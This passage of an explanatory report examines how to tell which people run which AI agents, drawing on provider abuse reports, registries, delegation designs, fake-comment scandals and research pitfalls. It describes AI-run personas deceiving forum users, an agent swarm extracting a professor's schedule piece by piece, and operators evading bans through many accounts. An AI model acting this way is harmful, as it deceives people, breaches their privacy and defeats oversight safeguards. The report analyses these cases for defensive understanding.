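The site where an AI agent posts or shops often has the weakest evidence of who runs the agent. It gets an account and an internet address, and the address may belong to a cloud company that rents machines to thousands of customers. But the operator also had to get a model, a computer and perhaps a way to pay, and the firms that supply these keep their own records.

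| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Platform where the agent acts | Posts, purchases, timing and login details | The agent's instructions and who pays for its model |
| Model provider | The customer's account, billing details and prompts | What the agent does elsewhere, and any use of other models |
| Cloud host | The customer's account and the machines it rents | How many people's agents share those machines |
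| Payment firm | The cardholder or business, and each purchase | Agents that never buy anything |
| Agent registry | The agent's identifier and the key or wallet that holds it | Who controls the wallet |

Each firm can at best count its own customers. Adding several firms' counts doesn't give the total number of people, because the same person may be a customer of more than one firm.

### What model providers have traced

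A company that sells access to a model receives every prompt and bills a customer for it. It can therefore connect accounts that look unrelated on a social network, for example if one customer used the model to write all their posts in a single session.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) traced about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI companies. The companies used the accounts for distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its model, Claude, in China.

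| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

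MiniMax made about 79% of the exchanges, so the effective number of principals, measured by activity, was only about 1.5.

The companies got their access through proxy services that resell Claude. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced accounts when Anthropic banned them, and spread its traffic across Anthropic's service and other companies' clouds. It also mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Two accounts that share a payment card may therefore have only a reseller in common, so treating them as one principal could be a false merge. Metadata that points to a named researcher is much better evidence of who was behind a request.

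Anthropic says it is highly confident in its findings and that other companies corroborated some of them, but its announcement doesn't include the underlying logs. None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. Just Security reports that OpenAI separately told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions. This makes the allegation against DeepSeek more plausible, but OpenAI is also a competitor, and its evidence doesn't concern the 24,000 accounts Anthropic reported. Anthropic also has a stake, since it uses the case to argue for controls on chip exports.

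Providers have found similar concentration in political campaigns. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes one operator who ran over 100 personas on X and Facebook. The operator used Claude to decide whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The operator sold this as a service to clients in several countries, so the personas had one operator but several principals. Anthropic doesn't give the number of clients, and it couldn't confirm government involvement.

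In a case from the Philippines, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) connected dozens of TikTok accounts to Comm&Sense, a marketing company. The company had used ChatGPT to write short comments in bulk and to draft sales pitches that mentioned five TikTok channels promoting President Marcos. OpenAI's investigators found the channels and saw the same comments under their videos. They identified the operator but not its client, so the principal may still be unknown.

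Even the text of the posts doesn't always show how many accounts one party controls. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described a ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a Russian media network, who generated seven tweets with one prompt. Six X accounts then posted six of them. One account had over 600,000 followers and another had 827. OpenAI couldn't confirm how the tweets reached the accounts, which also seem to have posted material from elsewhere. One person might have run all six accounts, or six owners might have got their text from the same supplier.

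The same doubt applies to an August 2026 case in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, one ChatGPT user made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at five countries. A shared logo designer is a good reason to investigate the channels, but it is weak evidence that one person runs them.

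Model providers sometimes have to rely on the same public evidence as everyone else. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that supplied comments and cartoons to networks on X. OpenAI thinks a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients probably employed the people behind one cluster, but it couldn't establish which institution the people behind the other worked for. It also linked the second cluster to more X accounts, none of which appeared to have posted text from ChatGPT. It made this link because these accounts had reposted the cluster's material, and accounts from both groups had quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours.

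Outsiders can check only part of these cases. Anyone can see that several accounts published similar text if the posts are still online, but only the provider can see the prompt that produced it and which customer typed the prompt. Readers therefore have to trust the provider when it attributes many accounts to one actor.

### Models that run on private machines

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The company that trained it then receives no prompts and sends no bills, so it can't see how many agents a person runs or what those agents do.

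In an unusually clear example from OpenAI's February 2026 report, a ChatGPT user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked the model to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". These status reports described 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, and thousands of fake accounts. They also mentioned experiments with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, which the teams ran themselves.

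OpenAI banned this one account. The posts it found online didn't appear to come from its models, so it learned about the wider operation only because someone had used ChatGPT for the paperwork. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, but the operation apparently went ahead without it. Investigators later found that a rare hashtag mentioned in the status reports had also appeared on several websites, which supports part of what the user claimed. But OpenAI says it "cannot prove or disprove all the user's claims", and the figures for staff and fake accounts come from the user's own reports, so they may have been exaggerated.

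A model provider's records are most useful for catching people who depend on its model. Someone who wants to hide a fleet of agents can use an open-weight model for most of the work, or split the work among several providers so that each sees only a small customer.

### Cloud hosts and payment firms

Agents that run on rented machines leave records with the cloud host. Otsuka and colleagues describe "workload identity", a short-lived certificate that shows which copy of a program is running, on which machine and under which cloud account. If one agent configuration runs as 1,000 copies, the host can tell the copies apart and see that they share an account.

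The certificate covers the running program but not what it will do. The cloud account may not belong to the principal. If a company hosts agents for 5,000 customers on machines it rents in its own name, the cloud host sees one customer. A person with accounts at three cloud companies looks like three customers.

Counts of machine identities are also easy to misread. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million machine identities in businesses, which found 144 for every human identity. The machine identities include keys and accounts for ordinary software, so the ratio doesn't mean that each employee has 144 AI agents.

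Card issuers usually have better evidence of a customer's name, because banks have to check who their customers are. Since January 2026, some Australian cardholders have been able to let an AI agent buy things for them through Mastercard's Agent Pay. Reid and colleagues explain that the shop, the shop's bank and the card issuer can each recognise that an agent made the purchase. The issuer could use this to count the cardholders who shop through agents. But there don't seem to be any published figures, and the count would leave out agents that only post, vote or write code.

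Agents can also pay without a bank by using x402, a system for making small cryptocurrency payments as part of an ordinary web request. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 11.6 million x402 payments over 30 days, averaging 5.5 cents each. The payments come from wallets, which anyone can create in large numbers without showing identification. Each wallet's payment history is public, so investigators can look for wallets funded by the same source, but they may not learn who that source is.

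### How many agents do registered owners hold?

A registry gives each agent a lasting identifier and records who holds it. The best public data come from registries that use ERC-8004, a blockchain standard launched on Ethereum in January 2026. Anyone can register an agent. The registration is a token in the owner's wallet, and it can link to a file describing what the agent does. *The Web4 Agent Economy* found 386,665 registered identities across 26 networks.

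*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 173,473 registrations on three of these networks up to 13 May. It measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every wallet has the same number of agents and approaches 1 if one wallet has nearly all of them.

| Network | Registered agents | Share held by the top 1% of wallets | Gini coefficient | Share with a valid file and a listed service |
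|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 58.5% | 0.733 | 3% |
| Base | 50,985 | 54.9% | 0.708 | 15% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 12.1% | 0.133 | 4% |

Ownership was even more concentrated among the first agents. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) covers 10,000 of them in 394 wallets, an average of about 25 each. The largest wallet held 779 agents and the top ten held 51.4%, so the effective number of wallets was at most about 36.

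These figures do not count people. On Base, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 registrations and transferred 6,909 of them to other addresses. Another platform, Olas, kept 605 registrations in one shared contract, each linked to a different service. Counting either the account or the contract as one principal could treat hundreds or thousands of owners as one.

On BNB Smart Chain, by contrast, agents are spread very evenly across wallets, which could mean that many people had about one agent each or that a few people had many wallets. Xiong and colleagues found that 85.2% of the network's agents with usable descriptions had one of two standard descriptions. A few operators with thousands of wallets would produce this pattern, but so would a popular app that gave all its customers the same description. The low Gini coefficient therefore doesn't show how many people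 are behind the agents, just as the near-perfect ratio of one agent per X account didn't on Moltbook.

Most of the registrations may not represent working agents. Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 had both a valid description file and a listed service, so dividing registrations by wallets is a poor way to estimate how many agents a typical owner runs.

The registry also lets people review agents, but it bars owners from reviewing their own. Because it identifies owners only by wallet address, an owner can get around the rule by using a new wallet. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of posting a review at under six cents.

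### A signed chain from a person to an agent

An identifier shows which agent is acting, but a site also needs evidence of who authorised it. *Position: AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting a site verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person has permitted this particular action. The design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one site with an account from another or give an app access to their calendar.

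Suppose Ana wants her agent to buy a blender by Friday. With authenticated delegation, the purchase could work like this:

1. Ana logs in to an identity provider, a company that vouches for its users on other sites. The provider issues an ID token, which is a signed statement about who she is.
2. She registers her shopping agent with the provider, so that shops can look it up.
3. She issues a delegation token that allows this agent to buy one blender for up to $100. The token expires at midnight on Friday.
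4. The agent gives the ordering job to a sub-agent, along with a second signed token. This one allows an order from one named shop, for up to $80, within the next hour.
5. The sub-agent presents both tokens to the shop. The shop checks the signatures, spending limits and end dates, and asks the provider whether Ana has cancelled her permission.
6. The shop charges the card that Ana has stored there and keeps the tokens as a record of who authorised the order.

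Each token can only narrow the permissions in the one before it. The shop will refuse a $500 order from the sub-agent, even if a malicious website tricked it into placing one.

The chain also helps with counting. If Ana's second agent shops at the same site, both chains lead back to the same account at the identity provider, so the shop can count her as one customer. The provider doesn't have to reveal her name, since a code that works like a nullifier would be enough. But if Ana has two accounts with the provider, or accounts with two different providers, the shop will count her twice.

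Reid and colleagues' August 2026 report for the Australian government combines principal binding, which marks agents that share a principal, with proof of personhood, so that a person can't escape the binding by enrolling again. Credentials like those behind AgentKit could supply the proof.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, propose a stricter design, partly because they think ERC-8004 doesn't tie an agent to a human who can be held liable. An approved institution first checks that the owner is a real person. The owner then gets an identity record on a blockchain, and each of their agents gets a record that points to the owner's. The agent checks its owner's biometrics before it follows instructions, and it gives other parties a zero-knowledge proof that it is running the registered program for the right person. In their example, a buyer's agent and a merchant's agent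 use these proofs to check each other before the buyer's agent pays for a laptop.

Because each agent's record points publicly to its owner's record, anyone could count the agents per owner without learning a name. The count would be accurate only if the institutions stopped people from getting two identity records. The public links would also let anyone follow one person's agents from site to site, which personhood credentials are supposed to prevent. Lin and colleagues have built only a prototype, so it is not known how well it would work against people who want to hide a fleet of agents.

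*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) also proposes combining a time-limited delegation from a human, which leads back to a principal, with fingerprints of the agent's model and behaviour. The fingerprints could reveal that someone has secretly swapped the model, but they are much less useful for counting people, because strangers often use the same model.

### Where the chain breaks

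Hundreds of copies of an agent can run under one identifier. This affects a count of people only if Ana shares the agent's credentials with friends or somebody steals them. Workload certificates could show that the copies run under different cloud accounts, but a shop normally can't access those records.

Chains also break when an agent from one company hands a job to an agent from another. Otsuka and colleagues write that OAuth works well for a single step of delegation but cannot connect several, and that no standard for verifying longer chains has been deployed. Companies that sell identity systems for agents use incompatible formats and trust different authorities. If Ana's agent asks a price-comparison company to place the order, that company's agent may present only its own key. The shop then sees the comparison company as the buyer, so all of that company's customers look like one.

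Many agents have no chain at all. Reid and colleagues note that a commercial platform can issue credentials to its own agents but has no incentive to issue them to anyone else's. People who run agents on their own machines have no comparable issuer. The standards for decentralised credentials are mature, but no issuer is widely trusted. Reid and colleagues compare this with the web, where encryption spread after the organisation Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically, but nobody has the standing or the funding to do the same for agents.

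Cancelling a credential is also difficult without a central provider, because there is no reliable way to notify everyone who might check it. Designers usually make credentials expire quickly instead, but this doesn't suit an agent meant to run for months.

Even a complete chain can end at the wrong principal. If one person sets up twenty shell companies, each with its own bank account, cloud account and model subscription, every party in the first table could see twenty customers with valid paperwork. A bank that asks who owns each company might discover the connection if several of the companies bank there and answer honestly, but if each company uses a different bank, the banks probably wouldn't discover it.

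The person at the end of a chain can also be a stand-in. In 2025 OpenAI banned accounts used to apply for remote jobs under false identities, in a pattern resembling known North Korean schemes. The organisers had used ChatGPT to write messages recruiting people in the United States to receive company laptops, which someone else would control remotely. An employer that checked the device and its location would find the company laptop at an American address, but the person living there wouldn't be doing the work.

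## What goes wrong when the count is wrong?

A false split counts one party as many, so its opinion gets too much weight and per-person limits barely affect it. People who are falsely merged into one party can lose a vote or an account because of something a stranger did. Most of the documented damage from both errors predates AI agents, including the largest case of overcounting, which involved a teenager and some marketing firms.

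### Twenty-two million comments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. Anyone could comment online, and the FCC received more than 22 million comments, a record. New York Attorney General Letitia James investigated the comments and published the results in 2021 as *Fake Comments*. The journalist Arbel (2021) reports in *New York Attorney General* that nearly 18 million were fake.

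| Who submitted them | Comments | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Firms working for Broadband for America, an industry group | Over 8.5 million | For repeal |
| A 19-year-old in California | Over 7.7 million | Against repeal |
| A group the investigators couldn't identify | Over 1.6 million | Against repeal |
| Everyone else | About 4 million | Both |

If we treat Broadband for America as one principal and the teenager as another, their squared shares alone sum to about 0.27, so the effective number of principals behind the 22 million comments was at most about 3.7.

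Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on its campaign, or about 50 cents per fake comment. The Attorney General's report, quoted by Law & Crime, found that the group wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. One executive wrote that the chairman should be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position".

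The group paid lead generators, firms that collect people's contact details for marketing. They were supposed to get each person's consent, mostly by showing the campaign next to offers such as discounted children's films, but they made up the consent instead. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* describes an advertising company that said it had signed up more than 1.5 million people, but had copied about 1.4 million of the names from a stolen database and most of the rest from a campaign it had worked on a year earlier. One comment for repeal carried the name of a man who had been dead for seven years.

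Three of the firms paid $4.4 million in settlements, and three more later paid $615,000, according to *New York Attorney General James Secures $615,000 from Companies*. Attorney General James found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, so she did not find that they had broken New York law.

The FCC's chairman had proposed the repeal before the fake comments arrived, so the FCC's decision to go ahead with it doesn't show that the comments worked. The clearest harm was to the people whose names the firms used and to anyone trying to read the genuine comments. Randolph May, who had filed comments in every net neutrality proceeding for 15 years, wrote that the volume of comments often overwhelmed the FCC's filing system and made it nearly impossible to search for useful evidence. His statement is attached to the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption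 of Recommendations* (2021).

The fake comments, split almost evenly between the two sides, also hid how lopsided the unique comments were. In 2018, Ryan Singel of Stanford University set aside form letters and duplicates and found about 800,000 unique comments, 99.7% of which opposed repeal. His filter also excluded comments from real people who had signed a form letter, so his result isn't a fair count of opinion either.

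### A disputed campaign in California

In 2021, Farrell and Schneier argued in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators had caught the fake net neutrality comments because they were fairly crude, and that AI would soon write comments that seemed genuine.

A possible example came in June 2025, when Southern California's air pollution agency was deciding whether to put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency normally gets fewer than ten comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 opposing the fees through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns. The board rejected the fees 7 to 5, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

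That headline goes further than the evidence. The reporters couldn't establish how the campaign had used AI, and CiviClick didn't respond to their questions. It's unclear how many of the comments were false. The agency's security staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders and got five replies. Two people confirmed their comments, and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, their replies would be compatible with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of the comments being false. The five probably weren't a random sample, because someone whose name has been misused has more reason to reply.

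CiviClick's chief executive told the website Campaigns & Elections that the company had contacted over half a million people in the region. If so, 20,000 comments would be a response rate of about 4%, and real people could have sent them by pressing a button.

People inside the agency told the reporters that the comments almost certainly influenced the vote. But nearly 40 local governments also opposed the fees, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to take the agency to court. If the comments did tip the decision, they helped block rules that the agency expected to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths.

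In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked prosecutors to investigate this campaign and a second one, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club had supported the rules, and the request is not a finding of fraud.

### What officials may infer from volume

A US federal agency making a rule has to invite "data, views, or arguments" from interested persons, consider what is relevant and explain its decision. If it ignores a significant point, a court can strike the rule down, whether one person or a million raised it. No agency has to follow the majority, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells the public that "the comment process is not a vote".

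Lawyers disagree about whether agencies may consider the number of public comments they receive. The Administrative Conference, which advises agencies on procedure, left the question open in 2021 and published statements from both sides. Richard Pierce argues that the number can't measure public opinion and should play no part in a decision. He blames fake comments on the widespread belief that the number affects decisions.

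Nina Mendelson thinks that whether the number of comments should matter depends on the law the agency is applying. When officials decide whether an animal is endangered, they must look at its habitat and chances of survival, not its popularity. But when they balance hiking against mining on public land, they have to weigh what people value. In *Should Mass Comments Count?*, she agrees that rulemaking is not a plebiscite but argues that a large volume of comments should make officials "think twice" and perhaps study public opinion properly. Her position seems the more practical one. An agency can treat a surge of comments as a reason to investigate, but the total alone would be a poor justification for a rule.

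Mass campaigns don't usually get what they ask for from federal agencies. Prasad's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns* compared campaigns' requests with the final rules on five points, such as which substances a rule covered. About 19% of the comments matched the changes on all five points, and 54% matched on none. Even a full match doesn't prove the campaign caused the change. A local board that includes elected politicians, like the one in California, may be easier to sway.

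A count can also matter in court. When the Trump administration argued against the Clean Power Plan, a climate rule, it cited the number of comments as a sign that the rule raised a "major question", which an agency can't settle without clear authority from Congress. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Comments and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2021) objects that this reasoning would let opponents help defeat a rule by flooding the agency with fake comments that support the rule.

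The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require agencies to check as far as possible that a human submitted each comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments and, if they posted only one copy, state how many matching comments they had received. These measures would not count people, since one person can pass a human check 500 times. The bill also defines a mass comment as identical or "substantively identical" to others, so a campaign could try to avoid the label by having a language model give each comment a different argument.

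A California bill, SB 1159, would stop AI systems from being treated as members of the public. Its sponsor says that AI-generated requests and comments are already overwhelming small local governments, according to KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (2026). Cases with a real person behind the submissions are harder. Planning Magazine mentions a British service that sends one resident's objection to every housing project under review. The resident may sincerely oppose them all, but a planner can no longer assume that an objector has looked at the plans.

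### Why apparent agreement is persuasive

Ordinary readers respond to numbers too. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. On their own they almost never got it wrong, but when everyone else gave the same wrong answer, they went along with it about a third of the time. The others were all working for Asch, so this majority had a single principal. Three or four of them had about as much effect as a larger group, and one person who gave the right answer greatly weakened the effect.

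Asch's volunteers answered out loud, and some of them conformed without believing what they said. *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), by Yousif, Aboody and Keil, is better evidence about belief. Volunteers read several articles that made the same economic forecast. Some read articles that each relied on a different source, while others read articles that all relied on the same one. Both groups were about equally confident in the forecast afterward.

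Small numbers can also matter online. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a single upvote as soon as they appeared. Their final scores averaged 25% higher than those of comments the researchers left alone.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), a *Science* article by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, warns about "synthetic consensus". It describes swarms of agents that keep the same identities over time, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, and adapt to people's reactions with little supervision. Such agents could join several unrelated communities, earn their members' trust and then express the same view in each, so that it seems to have arisen independently. Schroeder and colleagues also worry that one operator could harass people with agents that look like a mob, and that swarms could fill the web with text that later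 models learn from.

This is a forecast based on what AI can already do and what psychologists know about conformity, not a measurement of a real swarm's effect on an election. Many of the AI-assisted campaigns that OpenAI has exposed attracted little attention from real users, although the most convincing campaigns may have gone undetected.

In the closest thing to a field test, University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI-written accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments between November 2024 and March 2025. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used a second model to infer the age, gender and politics of the person they were replying to from that person's old posts.

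Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The researchers reported in a draft that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as people's comments. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

The moderators listed 13 accounts, which looked to other users like 13 people with very different lives. The deception is well documented, but the experiment tested how persuasive individual comments were. It didn't test the main fear about swarms, which is that several invented people who agree are more persuasive than one.

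### Why a hundred copies are worth one vote

Readers are right to give weight to agreement if the people who agree have made up their minds separately. Suppose a shopper thinks that a blender is as likely to be good as bad, and that each reviewer judges correctly 60% of the time. A favourable review is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the blender is good, so one such review raises the chance that it's good from 50% to 60%. Independent reviews multiply. If 60 reviewers like the blender and 40 don't, the odds that it's good are

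1.5^(60 − 40) ≈ 3,300 to 1

Now suppose that a hundred agents copy one principal's judgement. Once the first agent has endorsed the blender, the other 99 will too, whether it's good or bad, so each of them multiplies the odds by one:

(0.6 × 1^99) / (0.4 × 1^99) = 1.5

The shopper should still think there is a 60% chance that the blender is good, the same as after one review. A 60–40 split among independent strangers is therefore far better evidence than unanimous praise from one person's hundred agents. If the principal is the manufacturer, who would praise the blender whether or not it is good, even the first review provides no evidence.

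Counting the principals correctly doesn't guarantee that their judgements are independent. If a hundred shoppers each ask their own agent about the blender, and all the agents use the same model and read the same web page, they may all make the same mistake. Their hundred answers would then provide little more evidence than a single opinion.

### Damage to research

Researchers make the same mistake when they treat accounts with a shared operator as separate observations. Suppose a survey of 1,000 agents covers 100 operators with ten agents each. With 1,000 independent answers, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If each operator's agents all answer alike, the survey has only 100 independent answers, and the margin is almost 10 points.

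When operators have unequal numbers of agents, the effective number of principals takes the place of the sample size. If σ² is the variance of one principal's answer and p₁, p₂ and so on are the principals' shares of the sample, then

variance of the average = σ² × (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²) = σ² / effective number

This holds if the principals are independent and each principal's agents always agree. If the agents only sometimes agree, the loss of precision is smaller.

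Li's study of Moltbook may have counted some people's decisions many times. Li compared how regularly agents posted after the site's shutdown and reported a p-value below 10⁻¹¹⁷, meaning that chance would almost never produce such a large difference. The test treats every agent as independent, but Li also found signs that some people ran large groups of them. If one person reconnected fifty agents in one sitting, the test would count that single decision fifty times.

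Moltbook also shows how a mistake about who controls the agents can make people think they have discovered something about AI. Its agents seemed to found a religion called Crustafarianism, write manifestos against humanity and invent a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", and a related cryptocurrency rose 1,800%. The religion would be striking evidence about AI if thousands of separately owned agents had arrived at it without prompting, but only evidence about a few owners if they had told their agents to preach it.

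Li traced six of these viral stories and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent. That conclusion relies heavily on timing, which is a poor guide to who controls an agent. Li also cites better evidence from Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist.

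Companies that run experiments on their users may not know which accounts are human. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) shows how to estimate a change's effect on human users without that information. The method needs only the probability that each account is human, and compares groups of accounts with different expected shares of humans. It worked in a simulated social network. But the proof assumes that random influences on different accounts are independent, which would be false if one operator changed the instructions of a thousand agents at once.

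### Damage to oversight

Many safeguards apply to each account separately, so an operator with many accounts can get around them. A reputation system that counts endorsers is easy to manipulate when endorsements are cheap. If a marketplace gave a "trusted" badge to any agent with fifty reviews, and each review cost six cents, as on the blockchain registries, an operator could get the badge for $3.

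Limits on what each stranger may learn fail in the same way. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had an adversary use several students' agents to find out a professor's movements. Each agent asked the professor's agent about a single weekday, as a student arranging a meeting might, and the adversary combined the answers into a calendar for the whole week. The professor's agent had little chance of spotting the plan from any one request. The attack worked in 60% of runs with one set of models and 30% with another, though these rates are rough because each set had only ten runs.

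A regulator can also misjudge competition. Suppose ten shopping agents each make 10% of the sales in a market. Competition authorities measure concentration by adding up the squared percentages, which gives 1,000 here. Under US guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. If one company secretly owns six of the ten agents, the true figure is 60² + 4 × 10² = 4,000.

The count can decide whether a practice is legal. Competitors who agree on a price break US antitrust law, but the Supreme Court held in *Copperweld* (1984) that a parent company can't illegally conspire with a subsidiary it wholly owns. A regulator who miscounts the companies behind a group of AI agents may therefore see a cartel when one company runs them all, or miss a real cartel among several companies. These risks follow from how the law works, not from known cases involving AI agents.

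Incident records have a similar weakness. If forty agents each try once to break into a hospital's network, a log organised by agent shows forty minor events, and a rule that calls for a review after three attempts is never triggered. If one person is running all forty agents, a log organised by principal would show forty attempts by that person and trigger the review.

Suspensions are also much weaker when they apply to one agent. Suppose a platform catches each bad account with a 5% chance every week, and an operator has a hundred of them. If the platform suspends only the accounts it catches, the operator loses about five a week and can replace them in minutes. If it suspends everything the operator runs after catching one, the chance that the whole fleet goes in the first week is

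1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

The reseller that Anthropic traced replaced its accounts as they were banned. Principal binding, which links accounts to the person behind them, would let a platform ban all of that person's accounts together. But a platform that grouped accounts wrongly could remove a hundred innocent people for one person's offence.

### When many people look like one

Wikipedia made this kind of mistake around New Year's Day 2007, when an administrator blocked an internet address that had been the source of vandalism. Nearly everyone in Qatar reached the site through that address, so most of the country couldn't edit Wikipedia without an account for several hours, until an administrator lifted the block.

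Shared addresses are still common, especially on mobile networks and in countries that were late to get large blocks of addresses. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, reported in 2025 that sites limited traffic from heavily shared addresses about three times as often as traffic from other addresses, even though the shared ones were no more likely to send bot traffic. The same problem can affect four flatmates who each want a free trial, or staff who all connect through one office network.

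Political groups are at risk from a wrong count because their members do coordinate. In July 2018 Facebook removed a page called "Resisters", which it suspected of links to Russia's Internet Research Agency. It also deleted the event the page had created for a protest in Washington against a white nationalist rally. Five legitimate pages were co-hosting the event, and local activists were already planning to march, but the deletion treated the protest as if it belonged entirely to the fake page. The activists had to set up a new event and persuade people that they were real.

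Officials can silence people in a milder way by counting identical letters once. A letter signed by 20,000 residents has 20,000 people behind it, even if one campaigner wrote it. Mendelson points out that companies hire lawyers to write their comments and nobody doubts that the views are the companies' own. The Administrative Conference recommends that agencies include identical comments in their reported totals even if they display only one copy.

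Detectors may also mistake people who use the same writing assistant for one party, as the earlier simulation with Telegram channels suggests. There is not yet good evidence on how often platforms punish people as a result of this mistake.

### Which error costs more?

The answer depends on what the count is for.

| Decision | If one person counts as several | If several people count as one | Usually worse |
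|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | One person gets extra votes | Some people lose their votes | Depends on the margin and on who loses |
| Rate limit | One person gets extra free use | Strangers share one allowance | Neither by much, since both are easy to fix |
| Ban | An offender keeps some accounts | Innocent people lose theirs | Several counted as one |
| Investigation | A pattern goes unnoticed | Staff waste time on a false lead | One counted as several |

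In a vote, each mistake moves the total by one, but deliberate false splits all favour the same side. Suppose a proposal leads by 520 votes to 480. One opponent with 41 extra identities can defeat it. If the platform instead wrongly merges people at random and 4% of voters lose their votes, the proposal still passes by about 499 to 461. But mistaken merges are rarely random. If 41 supporters lose their votes because they live in one student residence and share a network, the proposal fails by 479 to 480.

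For decisions about particular accounts, a platform can work out how sure it needs to be. Let p be the chance that two accounts share an owner. Treating them as one is worthwhile if the expected harm of missing a real link is greater than the expected harm of acting on a false one:

p × harm of a false split > (1 − p) × harm of a false merge

Rearranging gives

p > harm of a false merge / (harm of a false merge + harm of a false split)

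If banning an innocent person is 19 times as bad as leaving an offender's second account running, the platform should be at least 95% sure before banning. If a false lead does a ninth as much harm as a missed connection, a 10% chance of a common owner is enough to open an investigation. In the earlier example of combined traces, a matching internet address gave a 9% chance of a common owner, and a second match raised it to 91%. The address alone would not quite justify an investigation. Both matches together would not justify a ban, but they would justify a shared rate limit if wrongly linking two people were as harmful as missing a connection.

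These thresholds apply to pairs, but banning a whole group can do far more damage. On the site with 10,000 separate owners, two false links per account put about 80% of the accounts into one group. If one member broke the rules and the platform banned the group's supposed owner, it would remove about 8,000 people.

A quick appeal makes a wrongful ban less harmful, so a platform that offers one can act on somewhat weaker evidence. But people who appeal a false merge have to show that they aren't the stranger whose address or software they share, and Douceur's result means they can't prove this without an authority that both they and the platform trust.

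## Should people have to disclose which agents they run?

A government or platform that can't work out who runs a group of agents could require the owners to disclose it. Several laws already require some disclosure about automated accounts, but most cover only whether an account is automated. As with bot detection, knowing this doesn't show how many people are behind the accounts.

| Rule | Would it reveal that an account is automated? | Would it reveal who controls it? | Would it reveal what else that person controls? |
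|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, if the AI interacts with people | Only under non-binding guidelines | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | No | Only for advertisers and marketplace sellers | No |
| California's bot law | Only if the bot would otherwise deceive people about a purchase or a vote | No | No |
| US ticket bot law | No | No | No, but it bans getting around ticket limits |
| Singapore's framework for AI agents (voluntary) | Yes, within an organisation | Yes, within an organisation | Yes, within an organisation |
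| Wikipedia's bot policy | Yes | Yes, by user name | Yes, for other approved bots |

### Europe's rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to design them to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Amendments that came into force six days earlier postponed other parts of the Act but did not change this date, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

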